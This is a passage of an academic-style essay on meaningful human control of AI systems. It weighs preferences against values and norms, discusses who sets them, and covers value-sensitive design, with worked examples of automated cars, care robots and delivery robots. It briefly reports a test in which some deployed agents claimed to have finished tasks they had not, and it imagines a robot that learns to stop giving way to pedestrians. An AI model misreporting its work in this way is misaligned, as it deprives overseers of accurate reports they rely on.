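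The proof refutes the assumption that one number per option is always enough. But the patient with a range of exchange rates still has preferences, and a preference theorist could build a robot that follows them. To get from the proof to values, we also need to claim that the gap exists *because* she cares about both comfort and privacy. That claim is very plausible here, and it is useful to a robot that has to explain to her what she is choosing between.

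Some philosophers think that a rational person would not have such gaps, because others could exploit them. Suppose the patient is due to have A+. Someone offers to swap it for B, and she agrees, since she has no preference between them. He then offers to swap B for A, and she agrees for the same reason. She now has A, which she likes less than A+. If he charged for each swap, he could keep taking her money without giving her anything better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Thornley and Petersen, reply that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, she refuses A. Under this policy, what she accepts depends on what she has refused before, which may seem odd but hardly seems irrational.

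Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be adequate for a system with a limited task, provided that the task raises no sharp practical or moral dilemmas. People planning a trip are usually willing to trade time against comfort, and a car that takes bends at a learned speed can do little damage if it gets that trade-off slightly wrong. The washing robot shows that a narrow task can fail the condition. A car that trades its passenger's time against a cyclist's safety also fails it, but the main problem there is that the passenger would be deciding how much someone else's injury matters. Kozlovski draws on the same research into value and rational choice to argue that the account of meaningful human control leaves the relevant reasons underdetermined, which becomes pressing once several people's values conflict.

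### The speeding driver

Imagine a man who always drives at 60 km/h through streets with a limit of 50. He buys an automated car that learns from his driving, and soon the car does 60 too. His preference is consistent, and his behaviour reveals it clearly. A car needs 44% more distance to brake at 60 than at 50, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. He has thought about this and would still rather get home sooner.

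His ranking seems to be the wrong thing to consult, although none of the earlier complaints about preferences quite fits him. He is not misinformed or malicious, and his ranking has no gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already point this way when they suggest that a car should obey the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's interpretation of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for it more generally. People have different duties as parents, employees and drivers, and we judge what they do in each role by the standards of that role. An AI system should likewise meet the standards of the role it fills, which for a narrow system means working out the right criteria for its particular task. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about much more general systems. They hold that an assistant's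 behaviour should conform to principles suited to its domain, including laws, norms and ethical standards, and that these should come from fair deliberation in society.

The standards for a car have to be public because other people depend on them. A pedestrian deciding whether she has time to cross assumes that the approaching car will drive more or less as cars usually do on that street. She cannot know what its owner has taught it. Public standards also make it easier to hold people responsible, because a court or an engineer can compare what the car did with what it should have done.

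Developers can ask people what they prefer or what meets a standard. For example, they could show people two recordings of a car and ask which ride they would rather have, or which car drove as a careful and considerate driver should. The man who speeds might choose the faster car for the first question and the slower one for the second, without contradicting himself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers who train systems on human comparisons usually ask something closer to the second question, such as how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmless. They conclude that these methods are better described as teaching a standard than as matching anyone's preferences. The comparisons are evidence about what the standard requires.

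Roles do not remove the need for judgement about which unwritten conventions a car should follow. Drivers conventionally leave a junction clear when traffic is queuing on the far side, and a car should do the same. But on some motorways it is also more or less a convention to drive slightly above the limit. A car that kept strictly to the limit there might force others to overtake it constantly, while one that joined in would be breaking the law, like our speeding driver. The car's role does not settle what it should do, because people disagree about what the role requires.

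Roles still leave room for preferences. The standards for driving leave open how gently to take a bend within the limit or which of two safe routes to use, and the passenger's preference is a good way to decide. In medicine, the standards themselves give authority to patients' preferences. A doctor who operates on a competent adult against her will violates one of the profession's most important norms, even if the operation is in the patient's interest. A thermostat in an office with one user and no visitors may need little besides that user's preferences. The argument from roles is strongest for machines that put other people at risk or serve them under professional rules, which include most of the systems that people worry about controlling.

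### Are values and norms reasons?

Veluwenkamp would object that moving from preferences to values and norms replaces one mistake with another, because he does not count values or norms as reasons. He thinks they can help us understand meaningful human control only through their relation to the right kind of reasons, and that discussing them is not helpful.

Values and norms belong to a different category from the facts that count for or against an action. When a car is behind a cyclist, her safety and the rule about minimum gaps are not themselves facts that count in favour of waiting. But designers cannot list every fact that will ever count for or against something a car does, so they need a way to find the important ones in advance. Values and norms may help them do this. One proposal is that designers can use values to identify which facts count, and norms to record what those facts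 usually require.

| Value | Facts it marks as counting | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist's safety | The width of the gap, the car's speed, whether she is wobbling | Leave a minimum gap when overtaking |
| The patient's privacy | Whether she is undressed, who can see the images | Keep cameras off during washing unless she agrees |
| The patient's health | A shadow on a scan, an earlier illness | Refer a doubtful scan to a doctor |

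The proposal passes the easy test of explaining exceptions to norms. A driver who crosses a solid white line to give a wobbling cyclist more room breaks a norm, but does so for safety. Following the norm is usually safer, but here crossing the line is. Someone who knew only the norm, and not that it was there for safety, would not know when to break it.

The idea that norms record independent reasons fits conventions less well. In Britain people drive on the left, but before they adopted this rule there was no more reason to drive on the left than on the right. Now that people follow the rule, oncoming drivers will be on the other side, which is an excellent reason to keep left. So some norms record reasons and others help to produce them. A car has to respect both kinds, but an engineer may sometimes depart from the first kind based on evidence from her sensors. Departing from the second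 kind is nearly always dangerous, even if the road looks empty.

Norms can also rest on something other than good reasons. Carers may have walked in without knocking because it was the home's rule, and the rule may have existed only to save time. Values are fallible too, in one sense of the word. Gabriel and Ghazavi say that philosophers generally use "value" for what *ought* to be promoted in the world. They also cite a working definition from Friedman and Hendry, who write about technology design, that values are what matters to people in their lives, especially ethically. Values in the first sense cannot lead a designer astray, but she has no direct way to detect them. She can learn people's values in the second sense by talking to them, but those values may be wrong, as people have been about the importance of racial purity or family honour. Designers always work with values in the second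 sense and hope that they match values in the first.

The proposal therefore answers only part of Veluwenkamp's objection. Values and norms are useful to designers, but they are only evidence of normative reasons and, like preferences, can mislead. Their advantage is that people can argue about their content. If a manufacturer writes that its car protects road users' safety, a critic can ask whether this includes people who cross mid-block, and the answer is either yes or no. It is much harder to argue this way about a column of learned numbers.

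Even the right values do not determine how much each fact counts. The image of a patient lying on the bathroom floor is a reason to use the camera when we consider safety and a reason not to when we consider privacy. A norm can settle the conflict, for instance that the camera switches on only when a sensor detects a fall, but someone has to weigh safety against privacy to write that norm.

### What a preference theorist can reply

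Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, think that Gabriel too quickly dismisses the idea that AI systems should follow idealised preferences, and they sketch their own version of it. The idea is stronger than the cases so far may suggest. A defender could remove the effects of bias and haste from a preference, as well as those of ignorance, and could ask what the care-home resident would want after living for a year with carers who knocked. Some reason internalists believe that enough correction leads everyone to the same moral motivations. If so, the defender might add, ideal preferences and moral reasons will support the same choices, and it makes no difference which of them a designer claims to follow.

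But corrected preferences lose much of what made preferences attractive. The designer cannot observe what the resident would choose after a year she did not have, so the designer has to estimate it, and her own ideals can easily influence the estimate. She also has to decide which imagined conditions would improve the resident's judgement. A year with carers who knock seems to be an improvement and a year with carers who mock the resident's modesty does not, although either would change what the resident wants. It is hard to explain the difference without saying that privacy and respect are worth having. A defender of corrected preferences could rely only on neutral corrections, such as more information and clearer thinking, but the resident's preference might well survive those.

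The preference theorist has a better reply about speeding. She can distinguish what people want to *do* from the rules they want everyone to follow. The speeding driver might rank three situations like this:

1. He drives at 60 and everyone else keeps to 50.
2. Everyone keeps to 50.
3. Everyone drives at 60.

If most drivers have the same ranking, each with themselves in the privileged place, they cannot all have their first choice. If they had to choose one rule for every car, each would pick the limit of 50. A manufacturer that programs all its cars at once is choosing one rule for many cars, so it makes sense for it to consult people's preferences about rules. On this view, traffic law is what people prefer when they have to choose for everyone, and it needs no special authority from values.

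This reply explains a good deal of what norms do, and it suits automated cars better than human drivers, but it doesn't easily explain why the second ranking should take priority. The driver prefers both that the rule exist and that his own car break it, and a machine built to satisfy him could serve both preferences. The natural explanation is that it would be unfair for him to benefit from other people's restraint without sharing it, but fairness is a value. A preference theorist who wants to avoid appealing to fairness can say that other people would never agree to his exemption. That answer works as long as those people have bargaining power. A patient with advanced dementia has almost no power to refuse a rule that suits her carers, yet we still want the robot that washes her to respect her privacy.

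Another reply is that the opposing sides are talking about the same thing. If a "preference" can be a considered judgement about which rule is better overall, it is hardly different from a judgement about values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list this among the word's possible meanings, and they want to use people's comparisons as data. Some of the dispute is therefore about what the word means. The remaining question is whether a designer may stop once she knows what people prefer, or must also ask why they prefer it and whether the preference is acceptable.

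Values bring difficulties of their own. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, side with Gabriel and with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues against preferences. They nevertheless argue that full alignment with values is impossible, and give four obstacles:

- who has the authority to choose the values when not everyone can take part;
- whether to choose a few values, which leave a lot open to interpretation, or many, which may conflict;
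- how to deal with values that change;
- how to teach or encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

They are writing about robots that keep learning new skills and will operate in circumstances designers cannot foresee. Narrow systems reduce the last obstacle but not the first, because a car meets fewer kinds of situations than a household robot.

Changes in what a person wants are a problem whether a robot is designed around preferences or values. A patient might insist on the private washing plan when the robot first comes, but two years later be used to the robot, like the shorter bath and say that the cameras no longer bother her. She may have outgrown an old embarrassment, or she may have given up, as the care-home resident did. Her choices would look the same in either case. The value of privacy is a reason to ask her, but the robot can't predict her answer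 from it. The robot's designer still has to decide how often it should offer to switch the cameras off.

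## Whose values and norms count, and what if they conflict?

A designer who decides how often a care robot should ask a patient about its cameras is making a decision about the patient's privacy. The patient, her family, her nurses and the people who write the law on medical data could all claim a say. Kozlovski quotes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's remark that reasonable people may disagree on the normative question of which reasons a system should track.

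The candidates are easier to compare for a simpler machine, such as a robot that delivers groceries along pavements. When it meets someone on a narrow stretch, it can stop or back up to a wider spot.

| Party | What they have reason to care about | What limits their claim to decide |
|---|---|---|
| User (the customer) | Getting her groceries on time | She is not on the pavement |
| Operator (a remote supervisor) | Being able to stop the robot, with few false alarms | She watches many robots at once |
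| Designer | Behaviour that she can predict and test | She has never seen most of the streets |
| Bystander (someone in a wheelchair) | Room to get past | She knows her own street but not the others |
| Legislator | Rules that work on every street | He may have written them before such robots existed |

If systems should track normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, the wheelchair user's need for room is a reason for the robot to back up even if no one consults her. The dispute is then about who gets to judge what the reasons are and how much they weigh.

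### Law, agreement and argument

The designer could defer to the law and build in only what it requires. Laws are public, they bind her competitors too, and voters can remove the legislators who wrote them. But the law on pavements may not cover robots, let alone whether they must back up. The law also protects a minority only if somebody has already won that protection. Wheelchair users might be able to rely on disability law, but a smaller or less organised group might have no such protection.

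Laws can also be unjust. Until 1956, the law in Montgomery, Alabama, required segregated seating on buses. A human driver could choose not to enforce the rule, but a fleet of automated buses that followed the law would have enforced it on every journey.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate the standards it must meet. They point out that this is easier than negotiating every detail of its design or finding a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

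How well an agreement protects a minority depends on how people reach it. Suppose 100 people use a street and five of them are in wheelchairs. If the robot always stops where it is, deliveries are faster and people walking behind it don't have to dodge. Say this is worth 1 point to each of the 95 people on foot, while each wheelchair user loses 10 points because she has to turn round and find another way. The total is 95 − 50 = 45 points in favour of stopping, and a vote would also favour stopping, by 95 to 5. A rule that gave all the weight to the strongest objection would make the robot back up.

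Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest considering rules of this last kind where people disagree significantly. They also discuss vetoes, for example for copyright holders whose work a system might copy, and giving priority to the people most exposed to a harm, who often know more about it. These rules protect minorities better than adding up points does, but we then have to decide which objections deserve protection. A resident who simply hates robots might object more strongly than the wheelchair users. One theory that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on requires a standard to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could *reasonably* reject. We need moral judgement to say that being unable to get down the street is a reasonable ground for objecting and that hating robots is not.

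People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree to, and that disagreement does little damage if everyone can run their own system without harming others. Pavement robots affect other people, so the designer would have to rely on hypothetical agreement. This is risky because a manufacturer can claim, without asking any wheelchair users, that they would have accepted its robot. Actual agreement can also preserve an unjust norm. For example, the care-home resident who had stopped wanting privacy might well agree to a rule that carers need not knock.

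Moral argument is better suited to such cases, because a good argument against a norm is no weaker when few people make it or when the norm is law. But someone has to judge the arguments, and that will often be the designer or an adviser she pays. People have also used moral arguments to defend unjust norms, including segregation. And moral arguments can go on indefinitely, while the designer has to choose a rule before the robot is deployed.

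A sensible arrangement would probably start from the law and let the people on the street settle what it leaves open, with a veto for anyone the robot would shut out. People would then use moral arguments to challenge either the law or what was settled on the street. A designer could refuse to build the segregated bus, but she wouldn't be entitled to program machines to break any law she dislikes.

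### When the reasons do not pick a winner

Even when it is settled whose reasons count, those reasons may not favor one option. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. The care robot's two washing plans were an example, since neither was better for the patient but they were not equally good. Some philosophers explain such cases by saying that "better" is vague, while Ruth Chang thinks the options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

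People can live with such choices, but a program that recommends options to a person (a decision aid) usually has to rank one option first. Kozlovski mentions a medical choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. Suppose a patient would live six years with the operation and three without it. To rank these options, the program needs a figure for how much a year in severe pain is worth compared with a year without pain.

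| Worth of a year in pain | Score for operating (6 years) | Score for not operating (3 years) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.7 | 3.0 | Not operating |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Tie |
| 0.55 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Operating |

The patient has thought hard and finds every figure from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable, so her reasons do not determine which one to use. The program's designer chose 0.55, so her doctor sees the operation ranked first.

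This ranking weakens tracking because it depends on something that is not one of the patient's reasons. If the designer had chosen 0.45, the program would have recommended the opposite, even with her illness and values unchanged. The program also fails a version of Nozick's test, which requires that it not rank the operation as better when it isn't. A second patient, who would live for ten years with only mild pain, would get the same recommendation, and a doctor who saw only the rankings could not tell that the reasons were decisive for only one of the two patients.

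Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking do not solve this. Telling the program to track only normative reasons doesn't help, since these are the reasons that fail to settle the choice. Restricting the program to a moral operational design domain removes some reasons, but those that remain can still conflict. Kozlovski also considers scoring every reason based on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale, but objects that the scores would need a common unit, which may not exist. He finds it absurd to calculate the best response to a mutiny, where a commander has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. This objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say only that reasons can be ordered. But their order wouldn't help the patient either, because a long life and a life without pain seem about equally distal.

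The ranking can weaken tracing as well. Suppose the doctor follows it and the patient asks why. "Because you will live longer" is true, but it doesn't explain why living longer should outweigh the pain. Kozlovski distinguishes three things we might mean by calling the doctor responsible:

- *accountability*: she is open to blame for the outcome;
- *answerability*: she can explain and justify the decision;
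- *attributability*: the decision expresses her own values.

The ranking damages accountability least, since the operation was a reasonable choice. But the doctor cannot justify the decision unless she knows about the figure of 0.55 and can defend it. The decision also expresses the judgement of a designer, who may have seen it as a technical setting, rather than the doctor's or the patient's values. Kozlovski similarly argues that when a program gives an organ to one patient over another, citing the first patient's age or number of children is not enough to justify the choice if other facts favour the second. He adds that people who can see good reasons on both sides may stop contesting what the program recommends.

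The damage to tracing is avoidable. Kozlovski reports that Santoni de Sio considers explainable algorithms neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. A hospital director who bought the program, knew about the 0.55 figure and expected to answer for it could satisfy the tracing condition, but the danger is that nobody at the hospital knows the figure exists.

Kozlovski does not offer a finished remedy. He wants researchers to establish how common these cases are, and names three avenues to explore:

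1. Design programs to detect such cases and flag them for a person.
2. Build in a method for resolving them. The program could adopt one precise meaning of "better", or make use of Chang's idea that a person can commit herself to an option and so give herself a new reason for it.
3. Look for ways to achieve meaningful human control that do not centre on reasons. Kozlovski doubts that this would work for tracking or for most decision aids.

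Flagging suits the case of the two treatments best. The program could show that its ranking reverses at 0.5 and leave the choice to the patient, who could then commit herself to one of the treatments, which no designer can do for her. However, somebody would first have to set the reasonable range at 0.3 to 0.7. If such cases are common, the program may also give recommendations too rarely to be of much use. And when a car has half a second to react, there is no time to consult anyone, so its designers have to make the choice beforehand and should record that they made it.

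### Values that change after release

A rule that is right when a system is released may not stay right. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) gives three causes of unintended consequences: a lack of care, ignorance that reasonable care would not have removed, and *indeterminacy*, meaning that the outcome depends on events and choices still to come. Designing for human values mostly helps with the first. Van de Poel argues that the other two are worse for AI systems than for older technology, because AI systems can adapt to their surroundings without human involvement.

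Suppose our delivery robot keeps learning after deployment, and learns that people step aside if it doesn't slow down. After a month it no longer gives way to anyone. Its designers built in consideration for pedestrians, and that value has been lost without anyone deciding to remove it.

Some researchers in *machine ethics* want to prevent this by building *artificial moral agents*, systems whose own moral capacities keep their development within moral limits. Van de Poel objects that we are very far from artificial moral intelligence, partly because we do not fully understand what human moral capacities consist of. If responsible AI depended on it, we ought to stop developing AI until it was ready. He also thinks that artificial moral agents could make matters worse. They would still face ignorance and indeterminacy, and judging by the history of technology, systems built to control their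 surroundings better tend to become more complex and more vulnerable to unexpected events.

Van de Poel's alternative is to keep the evolution of a system under meaningful human control through meta-values, such as reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. Unlike ordinary values, which apply to what the robot does on the pavement, meta-values apply to how it may change. For example, the robot could store earlier versions of itself, so that engineers who noticed it had stopped giving way could restore last month's version and find out what went wrong. Designers would build in the meta-values as constraints that the robot could not unlearn. Van de Poel does not include harm and fairness among them because what counts as harmful or fair depends more on context and is more likely to change.

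He accepts that this will not prevent every bad outcome. Restoring last month's software, for example, does not help a pedestrian the robot has already knocked over. He treats the introduction of AI as an experiment on society that needs its own rules and institutions. Someone also has to apply the meta-values. If the manufacturer likes the faster robot and the wheelchair users want the old one back, reversibility makes it possible to go back but does not determine who may order it. A robot that stopped learning before release would avoid much of the problem, although the street and its residents would still change around it.

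Defenders of artificial moral agents have a reasonable answer to the first objection, at least for narrow systems. A delivery robot needs to recognise and apply only a few moral considerations, not all of human morality. Baum and colleagues describe such a design by Jahn and colleagues. One module works out from explicit reasons which types of action are permissible, another chooses the most useful of these, and a guard enforces the limits. People can inspect and revise the reasons. The defenders could also say that van de Poel's second objection applies to safety devices in general, including his own monitors and stored versions. Testing can show whether a particular device prevents more trouble than it causes. A moral module could also act as a problem arises, whereas a stored version helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

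Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by Kilov and colleagues, in which language models did well on ready-made ethical vignettes but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features when these were buried in other detail. This is a problem for a robot on a busy street, which would have to pick out those features itself. A module that applies reasons people have listed and can revise is also a moral agent only in a modest sense, and van de Poel might not object much to it. His objections are stronger against a machine that revises its own moral limits, because it would be harder to say whose judgement it was following.

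### What designers can list in advance

A moral module for a pavement robot is plausible because the robot's task is bounded. Its designers can list most of what will matter, including the width of the pavement, people's speed and direction, wheelchairs, children, kerbs and ice. They will miss some things, such as police tape or a man who has collapsed, but they can program the robot to stop and call its operator when it encounters something unfamiliar.

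Some of this narrowness comes from the designers' decisions. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to spend his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Designers can avoid the problem by deciding that the car won't assess its passengers' destinations. This greatly shortens the list of reasons, but it is a moral decision about how far a machine may interfere.

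Baum and colleagues argue that nobody could write such a list for an open-ended agent like the one that handles a research leader's correspondence. They assume that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. A colleague's request is a reason to send her an unpublished manuscript, but an agent that grants half a dozen similar requests has circulated confidential work widely. Harm can also come from a pattern of actions rather than any single one. The agent might have a good excuse each time it declines a meeting but still turn away mostly students over a week, because students tend to ask at short notice.

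They say their assumption is a working one that experience could overturn for a particular domain, if repeated revision led to a stable general statement of the reasons. This may happen in a narrow domain, where engineers can keep correcting a list until new cases rarely add to it.

For open-ended agents, Baum and colleagues think that oversight must become *anticipatory*. Before the agent starts, the person it works for writes a *normative agenda*, which covers:

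- the purposes of the work;
- what the agent may and may not do;
- the values and commitments that should guide it where the rules run out;
- when it must hand a decision back to her.

This resembles the directive that Devitt wants commanders to sign, but Baum and colleagues expect the first version to be incomplete. The research leader would regularly read the record of the agent's actions, discover commitments she had forgotten to write down, such as making time for students, and revise the agenda. The technology must therefore represent reasons and exceptions, not just fixed rules, keep records she can realistically read, and apply her revisions quickly and reliably. She would have to answer for harms within her role even if she had done nothing wrong, and the students could demand that she do so, though she would not necessarily be to blame.

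Baum and colleagues admit that all this could produce tidy documents without real control, and that it demands a lot of the person's time. They also acknowledge problems with current technology, citing a test by Shapira and colleagues in which some deployed agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off deploying high-risk agents until the agents can meet these demands.

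They say their proposal would need further work to cover oversight shared by several people or held by an institution. A city that wanted such an agenda for its delivery robots would still have to decide who writes it.

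## How are values and norms turned into design requirements?

Even if a city settled who writes the agenda for its delivery robots, someone would still have to turn a value such as "consideration towards pedestrians" into a requirement that engineers can test, such as stopping at least half a metre short of anyone in the robot's path. The best-known methods for doing this are called *value-sensitive design*. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) explains that they make human values the central focus of design, on the premise that no design is free of values and that designers do better when they state theirs openly.

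Designers who follow the approach usually carry out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out what the relevant values mean and whom the machine will affect, including people who will never use it, such as a cyclist in front of an automated car. In the empirical investigation, they find out from those people what matters to them. In the technical investigation, they study how particular features of the machine help or hinder those values. Verdiesen (2024) organises the thesis *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* into these three phases.

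### The values hierarchy

In 2013, van de Poel proposed a *values hierarchy* for turning values into design requirements, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. According to Delft Design for Values (2018), he meant it to help engineers specify values systematically, and one of his examples is a system for keeping chickens.

His lecture slides, published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, distinguish *conceptualising* a value, which is clarifying what it means in general, from *specifying* it, which is making it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. A philosopher could conceptualise safety without knowing anything about cars, but specifying it for cars requires someone who knows details such as the width of the lanes. The same value can also lead to different norms in different places. For example, safety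 requires 300 drones flying in formation over a football stadium to keep much stricter distances than a military drone over a desert.

The slides also connect values to reasons. If a car's safety is valuable, there is some reason to respond positively to a safe car, but probably no such reason to respond positively to a red one. This partly answers Veluwenkamp's complaint that values are not reasons, by showing how the two are related.

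Each layer specifies what the layer above it would require in the given situation, and exists *for the sake of* that layer. A car keeps 1.5 metres from a cyclist for the sake of leaving her enough room, and it leaves her enough room for the sake of her safety. A requirement that exists for the sake of a value need not guarantee it, and other requirements might serve the value equally well. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide for people who develop farming technology, points out that the steps are translations, not deductions, so two competent designers can start from the same value and end up with different machines. Van de Poel therefore asks whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value, and whether the norms together are enough.

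In Dignum's second description of the upward link, meeting a requirement in a given context *counts as* following the norm, and following the norm counts as respecting the value. This is a stronger claim, because a designer can sincerely choose 1.5 metres for the sake of safety and still be wrong that it counts as safe, for example in a strong crosswind. When a system meets its requirements but fails the value, the usual reason is that somebody recorded what a requirement was for, and other people later took this to mean that meeting it was enough to respect the value.

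### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose an automated car in Britain comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit and a solid white line along the centre. Three values are at stake: lawfulness, the cyclist's safety and the driver's time.

Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Drivers must not cross a centre line that is solid on their side, with a few exceptions. For example, they may cross it to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, if necessary and if the road is clear. The Code sets no maximum time for waiting behind a cyclist, so the designer of an automated vehicle has to choose one.

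| Value | Norm | Design requirement | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's safety | Leave her enough room | Pass at least 1.5 m from her, at no more than 30 mph | Official advice |
| Everyone's safety | Overtake only if the road is clear | Pull out only with at least 80 m of empty road ahead | Designer's calculation |
| Lawfulness | Do not cross a solid line, except to pass a slow cyclist | Cross only if she is doing 10 mph or less | Law |
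| Driver's time | Do not keep the driver waiting needlessly | Overtake after 60 seconds if the road is clear | Designer's choice |

The 80 metres is the total distance that the overtaking car and an oncoming car cover during the manoeuvre. If the car pulls out 10 metres behind a cyclist doing 10 mph and pulls in 10 metres ahead of her, it has to gain about 27 metres on her, including the lengths of the car and the bicycle. At 30 mph this takes three seconds. The car travels 40 metres in that time, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed. The calculation leaves no margin for error and assumes that the oncoming driver is not speeding, so a careful designer would choose a larger number.

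The law also leaves the designer to decide how the car applies the 10 mph limit. If the car's estimate of the cyclist's speed can be wrong by 1 mph, she can either let the car cross only when the estimate is 9 mph or less, which rules out some lawful overtaking, or use 10 mph and accept that the car will sometimes break the law.

The norms conflict when the cyclist is doing 12 mph. Say the lane is 3.25 metres wide, her elbow is 1 metre from the kerb, and the car is 2 metres wide with its mirrors. If the car stays in its lane, it will pass 25 centimetres from her elbow. To leave 1.5 metres, it has to cross the line by 1.25 metres, which is illegal at her speed. The road ahead is clear and the car has been behind her for a minute, so it is supposed to overtake. No behaviour meets all the requirements, but removing any one of three would solve the problem:

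- without the requirement about the gap, the car could squeeze past her;
- without the requirement about the line, it could cross;
- without the requirement about waiting, it could stay behind her.

Legislators set the 10 mph limit and officials set the 1.5 metres, but the manufacturer made up the 60 seconds, so it should drop the 60 seconds. If the solid line continues for half a mile, staying behind the cyclist takes two and a half minutes instead of the one minute it would take at 30 mph, so the driver loses 90 seconds. He can take the wheel and cross the line himself, but then he is the one breaking the law. If the manufacturer thinks the limit is too strict for cars that measure speed better than people do, it can ask the legislators to change it.

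Waiting is not always the safest choice, though. A queue may build up behind the car, and an impatient driver at the back may try to overtake everyone at once. A designer who listed only the driver's time as a reason to overtake would miss this danger to other people.

### What the Delft studies found

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology studied a similar scene in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and six from industry. The experts watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist who was going half as fast. Solid double yellow lines prohibited crossing into the opposite lane, which was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting.

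From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues identified 13 categories of reasons that a car should consider. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules. The researchers propose that cars prioritise safety, act pragmatically where strictly obeying the rules would undermine important values, and deviate from rules only within limits and with a justification.

This is useful evidence of what informed people find reasonable, but a manufacturer cannot treat it as permission to cross the line. The researchers recruited the first experts through their own professional networks and the rest through referrals, and did not intend the sample to represent cyclists or voters. It also matters which value the law obstructs. The driver who crossed a line to give a wobbling cyclist more room broke the rule for her safety, while a car that crosses because its passenger has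 a meeting breaks it for his convenience, and the manufacturer would be making that decision for every car it sells.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, turned the same kind of scene into equations. While the car drives, their software gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies each of three parties:

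- the policymaker's score is 1 while the car is on its own side of the road, and falls as it moves further over the line;
- the cyclist's score falls if the car comes too close to her, or follows closely for too long;
- the driver's score falls if the car spends too long close behind the cyclist.

If a score drops below a set threshold, the software makes the car plan a new path. In simulations, this triggered replanning when the car's current path no longer suited one of the parties. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but they cannot show that the scores match what cyclists or policymakers care about. The researchers did, however, base their choice of variables on studies of human behaviour.

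Each score falls exponentially at a rate set by its own constant. The policymaker's score, for instance, is e^(−0.2*d*) when the car is a distance *d* over the line. The researchers used 0.2 for every constant and say that others can adjust it. With distance in metres and time in seconds, crossing by 1.25 metres lowers the policymaker's score to 0.78, and following for ten seconds beyond the driver's limit lowers his score to 0.14. If the cyclist's safety score falls at the same rate, passing half a metre too close to her lowers it only to 0.90. The choice of constants and thresholds determines how many seconds of waiting count as much as half a metre of lost room, just as the figure of 0.55 determined which treatment the medical program ranked first.

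The label designers give a value can also affect the requirement they derive from it. *CARE-Drive* uses the same cyclist scene and describes the conflict as a trade-off among legality, efficiency and comfort. Designers who classify the gap as a matter of the cyclist's comfort will be tempted to reduce it to save the driver time, while those who classify it as a matter of her safety will probably treat it as a fixed limit.

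### Getting a program to find the conflicts

We could find the conflict at 12 mph by hand because there were only a few requirements. A real system may have hundreds. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, describe a method that lets a program do the searching. Designers and other stakeholders first state their goals, including the value that each ethical goal serves. Software then translates the goals into rules in a language called SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The rules are close to ordinary English and say what must happen *when* something else does, *unless* there is an exception, and *within* what time. The car's rules might read:

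- when the car overtakes a cyclist, then it keeps a gap of at least 1.5 metres;
- when the centre line is solid, then the car stays on its side, unless the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less and the road is clear;
- when the car has followed a cyclist for 60 seconds, then it overtakes, unless the road is not clear.

A checking program looks for *situational conflicts*, possible situations in which one rule requires something that another forbids. It would report the 12 mph case, but only if someone had entered the fact that keeping the gap means crossing the line on a road this narrow. The rules themselves don't include this fact, and they would not conflict on a wider road.

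Silva Junior and colleagues tried the method on a network of body sensors that monitors patients' health. Patients can consent to full or partial monitoring and change their minds. The program found two rules that conflict when a patient switches to partial monitoring while the network is tracking her outdoors. One requires the tracking to stop, and the other requires it to continue.

The network's engineer then met with two experts in requirements engineering to resolve the conflict. The engineer said switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed that the network should anonymise the data and transmit it differently, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

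The program did what its designers wanted, since it found the problem before anyone built the system and identified the rules responsible. The resolution is more worrying, because the consent rule was meant to protect the patient's autonomy. Anonymous data may protect her privacy, but the tracking continues even though she asked for it to stop. No patient took part in the meeting. The rules are now consistent because three people deleted the one that conflicted with the others, and the program cannot flag that deletion as a problem. Silva Junior and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and plan larger studies.

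### Where the values come from

The quality of a hierarchy depends on the values at the top, so designers need a way to find them. IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE, sets out a process for this. According to IEEE's *Value Based Design*, international standards bodies adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) presents it as a way for organisations to build responsible and ethically founded systems.

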